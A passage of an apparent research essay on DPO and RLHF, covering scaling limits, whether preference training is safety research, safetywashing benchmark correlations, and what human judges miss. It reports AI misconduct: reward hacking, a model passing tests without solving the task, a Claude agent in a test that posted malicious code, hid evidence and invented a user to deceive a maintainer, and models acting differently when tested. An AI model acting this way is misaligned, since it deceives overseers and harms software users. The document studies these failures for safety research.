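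Some faults appear only on large clusters. Geng and Lambert recall that Ai2 ran into almost every possible problem when it scaled up its DPO training. The fixes involved communication between GPUs, how the software split the model across them, and how it computed the model's outputs. A full search over learning rates for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model needed about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run, but took several days because the cluster was unstable. The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days, and the team lost at least one of those days to similar problems.

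A method that works in short training runs can also fail in longer ones. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tested design choices on an 8-billion-parameter model for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some became unstable beyond that point. A group with four GPUs would need about six weeks to reach 4,000 GPU-hours, so it would probably never see the instability. Outsiders can learn from Ai2's published code and training logs which faults occurred and how the team fixed them, but they cannot test their own method for the same faults without a large cluster.

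Small studies also mostly lack information from users. A company with a popular chatbot can see which answers people rate badly and what they ask next, and can check whether a new version does better. WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and the votes from Chatbot Arena give researchers realistic prompts and some judgments, but not the reactions of a model's own users to each new version. Collections of real conversations can also be lopsided. Ettinger and colleagues took many of their prompts from WildChat, and in one intermediate set of about 58,000 examples, a role-play character called Natsuki came up 1,284 times. The team cut every character to at most ten examples.

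The stages of a pipeline also affect one another. Geng and Lambert compared two SFT models for Olmo 3 and found that the weaker one was much better than the other after DPO. A team that chose between them by SFT benchmark scores alone would have picked the model that ended up worse. Their slides include no scores or explanation for this result.

Similarly, when the Olmo team limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers, the DPO model became more concise and scored lower, especially in mathematics. After RLVR, however, it outperformed the DPO model that had scored higher before. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that concise answers made better use of the roughly 8,000 tokens allowed per answer during reinforcement learning of the 7-billion-parameter model. If so, a different limit could change which DPO model is the best starting point.

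The results for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model show how much a later stage can change the effect of DPO:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 27.5 points, but only 17.6 points of that gain remained in the finished model, so a study that stopped after DPO would have overstated the final improvement. The stage at which safety declined depended on the model. This model's safety score fell by about three points during DPO and barely recovered, while the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose slightly during DPO and fell during RLVR.

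NVIDIA's teams developed teacher and student models in parallel, often with different SFT data, and the student learned poorly from teachers that reasoned differently from it. A short round of SFT on the teachers' data before distillation reduced the problem. *MOPD* (2026) reproduced the problem on a 30-billion-parameter model by replacing its mathematics teacher with a stronger but dissimilar one. With one version of the loss, training collapsed after about 18 steps, and scores on two benchmarks fell from about 52 and 65 to below 1.

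Open pipelines narrow this gap more than the others. A university group can download Olmo 3 after SFT, change the preference data, and continue with Ai2's own code and reinforcement learning prompts. Carrying a change through to the end of the pipeline still takes a lot of compute. One pass through the reinforcement learning data for the 7-billion-parameter Think model took seven days on five machines. With eight GPUs each, that is 6,720 GPU-hours, or 100 to 200 times as many as a Zephyr training run.

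### From a mechanism to a particular company's model

A small experiment is often enough to show that a mechanism exists. Razin and colleagues demonstrated likelihood displacement in experiments that do not require a cluster. A different result in a larger model would not make their finding false for the models they tested.

Showing that displacement matters at scale requires other evidence. Meta's added SFT term is a clue, since the company thought the falling probabilities were worth preventing in a 405-billion-parameter model. But Meta published no comparison with and without the term, so outsiders can't tell how much harm it prevented. The Llama 3 paper also doesn't report the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues found.

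In the Pythia experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, larger models were less prone to over-optimization under DPO. NVIDIA saw the opposite in RLHF, where larger and more capable policies exploited the reward model more, particularly when it was smaller or weaker than the policy. These results are compatible because DPO has no separate reward model that could be weaker than the policy. But someone who knew only the Pythia result could easily have expected over-optimization to decrease in larger systems.

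Comparisons between methods are at least as fragile. Li found a spread of 19.3 percentage points between training methods on school mathematics, but only about half a point on MATH, a harder set of problems. The rankings also changed with model size. A group can strengthen its case by testing several model sizes and tasks and checking whether the effect grows or shrinks. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* applies the same idea to training time, using the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a 16,000-GPU-hour run to forecast the rest. Such a forecast is more informative than one small result, but it can miss a fault that begins only at a larger scale.

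Researchers can conclude that a particular company's model has a problem only if they know how the company trained it or can test it. Companies vary widely in how much they disclose about training. NVIDIA's October 2026 report gives each teacher's share of the distillation and the hardware that ran it. Lambert and Timbers' survey includes nothing from OpenAI after InstructGPT and no recipe from Anthropic or Google. Without a published recipe, a finding about DPO supports only the claim that the same thing could happen if the company uses DPO on similar data without a safeguard.

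A company that has stopped using DPO may still have related problems. Distillation trains a student model to behave exactly like its teacher, so if a chat teacher has learned to exploit its reward model, the student will tend to copy that behaviour. A failure first studied in a simple pipeline can therefore appear in a model whose final training stage uses neither preference pairs nor a reward model.

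Testing a finished model can reveal a change in behavior but usually not its cause. If a chatbot refuses fewer harmful requests than its predecessor did, the cause could be likelihood displacement, new SFT data, a different reward or a deliberate change of policy. Researchers can check Olmo 3 for displacement by comparing the probabilities of the chosen answers before and after DPO. With a model available only through a company's website, they can measure refusals but cannot trace them to a stage of training.

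## Whether preference optimization counts as safety research

Papers on preference optimization usually describe their subject as alignment, which many readers take to mean safety. Whether the work counts as safety research depends partly on the definition. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines a simple one, under which a project qualifies if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Safe RLHF meets this definition, but a new loss function designed only to raise a chat win rate does not. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, look at results instead of aims, and want safety research to make models safer than ordinary progress in AI would have.

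### How "alignment" came to mean two things

In older language research, alignment meant matching the words of a sentence with the words of its translation, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Its safety-related meaning has a different origin. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who saw very capable AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. For people with that worry, alignment means getting such a system to pursue the goals its makers intended.

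Training chatbots became part of safety research around 2021. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from Anthropic, argues that the best way to study the alignment of increasingly advanced AI is to start with a test case: making a current model helpful, honest and harmless.

Later work often used the word "alignment" without connecting it to safety. The 2025 textbook divides alignment into "instruction alignment", which uses supervised fine-tuning, and "human preference alignment", which typically uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both describe ways to make today's models more useful. Some texts use the word in both senses. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) defines the problem as ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, then develops training objectives for tasks such as summarization.

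*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a reason for this drift. A common definition of alignment covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour, but scientists don't know what goals current models have, if any, so in practice they study only behaviour. A model can behave well for bad reasons, though. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could cheat on a programming task by writing code that passes the tests without solving the task, but decides not to because a grader would probably catch it. A preference label would record the model's answer as good despite this motive.

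Meeting the maker's intentions is different from preventing harm. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) compares alignment to engineering requirements. A system can satisfy every requirement and still hurt someone in a way nobody considered.

The double meaning of "alignment" probably affects which work gets money and attention, though it is hard to say how much funding it has redirected. A funder that supports "alignment" could be paying for a study of deception or for a way to make chatbot answers more pleasant. The second is easier to finish and publish, because a group can measure a win rate in an afternoon. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) points out that broad ideas of alignment survive only while they stay abstract, since training requires a measurable signal. In a DPO paper that signal is a set of preference pairs, so "better aligned"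 means closer to the choices of a particular labeller or judge.

### Why it might count

The most direct argument that preference training is relevant to safety is that developers use it to shape how models behave. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) says that moving from instruction following to preference optimization substantially improved models' ordinary behaviour. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones.

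Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and led alignment research at OpenAI, has made the fullest case for working on it. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he writes that the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with AI assistance, and train it to take the ones they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in the problems that would come later. He argues that a working version made those problems worth studying and supplied parts for more ambitious proposals, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

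This is a good argument for the first demonstrations of RLHF but a much weaker one for another variant of the DPO loss. Christiano himself writes that studying or improving RLHF is not automatically alignment research, and that researchers need to argue that each project addresses an important failure. Several large developers have dropped the separate stage of training on preference pairs, so the argument now applies better to learning from judgments in general than to DPO.

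Some failures of preference optimization are clearly safety failures. Likelihood displacement can undo safety training, and over-optimization is a small, measurable case of a system raising its score at the expense of what people wanted. Other failures, such as answers that grow too long, are mostly a nuisance. Studying them can still help with safety if the same mechanism also produces dangerous behaviour, but researchers have to show that it does in each case.

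Open research also lets outsiders check companies' claims. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) ask companies to disclose details of their RLHF training so that others can audit it. Until companies do, outsiders can check open models far more thoroughly than private ones.

### What most papers measure

Papers proposing new preference methods mostly report chat win rates and scores in subjects such as mathematics. Ren and colleagues tested whether benchmarks like these measure anything distinct from general capability.

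They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same mean and spread. They then computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$ and $v_j$ is that benchmark's weight, the model's capabilities score is

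$$c_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\,v_j$$

This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Llama 3 70B Instruct, for example, scored 4.58, and Llama 2 7B Chat scored −1.86. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the two rankings. They did the same with the amount of computing used to train each model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
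|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | an LLM judge likes the answers | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | website visitors prefer the answers | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| ETHICS | the model recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | the model avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | decisions differ little between social groups | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Sycophancy | the model doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

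Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 40% as low. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the two preference benchmarks correlate with capability benchmarks about as strongly as those benchmarks correlate with each other. Some of the best base models scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models. A company could therefore train a larger model, report a higher "alignment" score and describe the result as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

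The figures are uncertain because the study covered at most 26 models. The true correlation for Chatbot Arena could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. The study also dates from 2024, and newer models may show a different pattern.

A correlation across different models also doesn't show why a score rose within one experiment. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, which measures how good a model's stated probabilities are. It mostly tracks accuracy in comparisons of different models, but it may isolate calibration in comparisons of techniques on a single model. Similarly, a DPO paper that starts every method from the same SFT model holds most of that model's capability fixed. A higher MT-Bench score then shows that DPO made the answers more appealing to the judge, but it provides little evidence about harm.

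The sycophancy result is more encouraging for anyone looking for a research topic. More capable models were more sycophantic, so if a method reduces sycophancy, greater capability is unlikely to be the reason.

### Whether better training speeds up AI

Critics of Christiano's essay argued that RLHF had made AI more dangerous by making it easier to sell. One commenter called RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano replied that the chat format and easy access mattered more, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

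Christiano and the commenter disagreed less about the amount of money than about its effects. The commenter estimated total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which would make $10 billion 2 to 5% of the total. Christiano guessed that without the release of ChatGPT, AI with general human-level abilities would arrive one to four weeks later, while the commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and the commenter attributed at least half of its effect to RLHF.

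Neither Christiano nor the commenter could point to a clean experiment. The commenter cited Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved badly and had apparently received only supervised training. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply done that training poorly. AlpacaFarm's results give Christiano some support, since PPO brought only a moderate gain over supervised fine-tuning. But a company also needs a chatbot that rarely embarrasses it, and an average win rate is a poor measure of that.

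A different critic argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and that otherwise it accelerated AI. Christiano answered that doing something earlier has value in itself, and that any acceleration has to be weighed against the benefits.

Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) extends the criticism to most alignment work. Nielsen argues that making powerful systems acceptable to customers and governments attracts investment, so companies will pay for this "market-supplied safety" themselves. Other people can also reuse the techniques for less careful purposes. With DPO, this takes little more than swapping the chosen and rejected answers. Nielsen suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society.

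DPO both sped up product development and made products safer, since universities and companies alike adopted it within months. Most later variants have probably done little of either. If a new loss performs about as well as properly tuned DPO, it can't have sped up development or improved safety much.

### What judges fail to see

Preference training can only teach what the judge notices. Casper and colleagues sort this and other weaknesses of RLHF into tractable problems, which better methods could solve within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which can't be fully solved without something other than RLHF. They count 13 tractable problems and 10 fundamental ones, though they say the boundary is not sharp. The table lists six of these problems alongside the academic work that addresses them.

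| Problem | Type | Academic work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers make careless mistakes | tractable | losses that allow for wrong labels |
| Labellers see only part of what happened | tractable | little, since most datasets contain only text |
| Reward models are hard to evaluate | tractable | RewardBench and its successors |
| One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | fundamental | separate labels, or a range of scores per answer |
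| Optimizing an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | fundamental | KL penalties, early stopping, ensembles |
| People cannot judge difficult tasks well, and models can mislead them | fundamental | very little in preference optimization |

The last row matters most for advanced AI. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checked summaries written by a model and missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Even infrequent missed errors can affect training. In one of their examples, evaluators always see that action A is worth 1. They recognize that B is worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its value in the other 60% and score it 0. B's average score is 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons. If A and B were two answers in a DPO dataset and the reference model gave them equal probability, the ideal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would choose A about 98% of the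 time.

A better loss function cannot correct flaws in the preference labels, because it only makes the policy follow those labels more closely. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend using RLHF as one of several safety measures that fail in different ways.

Christiano's recent statements are far more urgent than his 2023 essay. Field reports in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" in Toronto in November 2026. Wells quotes him in *Driverless* (2026) putting the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Field also reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who hosted the lectures, called RLHF a temporary fix because it trains models to get high scores instead of helping people.

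One of Christiano's examples was a Claude agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code, hid the evidence and created a false user to persuade the software's maintainer that its request was reasonable. Someone comparing two polite messages from that agent would have had no reason to reject either. Models can also recognize tests and adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to want, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

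The three-year forecast is one expert's judgment about systems far more capable than anything a university trains. The point about scores doesn't depend on that forecast and is consistent with what Christiano wrote in 2023. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano now expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single existing approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. If he is right, research on judges has a useful role, and research that takes the judge's choices as correct has a smaller one.

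### Three tests for a single paper

A reader can ask what a paper measures, whether the gain remains after controlling for capability, and whether the paper concerns errors that the judge misses.

Researchers can control for capability using Ren and colleagues' method. Suppose that, across many models, safety benchmark scores rise by 5 points for each extra point of capabilities score. A new training method raises the capabilities score by 1 point and the safety score by 12. General improvement would account for 5 of the 12 safety points, leaving 7 that the method may have added. A group without the means to test dozens of models can at least apply every method to the same starting model and report ordinary capability benchmarks beside the safety results.

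The Zephyr paper measures chat quality but not safety, so its capability gains can't be compared with any safety gain. GPT-4 both labelled the preference data and judged the chat responses, so an error it overlooks could have gone unnoticed at both stages. Zephyr gave safety researchers a cheap, repeatable recipe to experiment with, but the paper is about making a better chatbot.

Safe RLHF does much better because it measures harmful answers directly. Its comparison with PPO using single overall labels is also a reasonable control for capability. That run gained mostly in helpfulness, so a general improvement in the answers probably doesn't explain most of Safe RLHF's safety gain. The paper does less well on hidden errors because its labels cover only harm that crowdworkers could recognize in a single answer.

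*Unintentional Unalignment*, the study of likelihood displacement, measures how often a model refuses harmful requests before and after DPO. Its main result is that refusals fell, so the control has to rule out general damage to the model. Training on a filtered version of the same dataset raised refusals, which suggests that the choice of preference pairs caused the drop, although the filtered runs also used far less data. The paper is good safety research on a failure that a person reading the answers would have spotted immediately.

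A small group could use code to study errors that labellers miss. Labellers would compare pairs of programs without running them, and the group would train a policy on their choices with DPO. It would then run software tests that neither the labellers nor the policy had seen. If the labellers' approval rises while fewer programs pass, the policy has learned to write faults that people overlook. Repeating the experiment with labellers who can run the programs would show how much this extra information reduces the problem.
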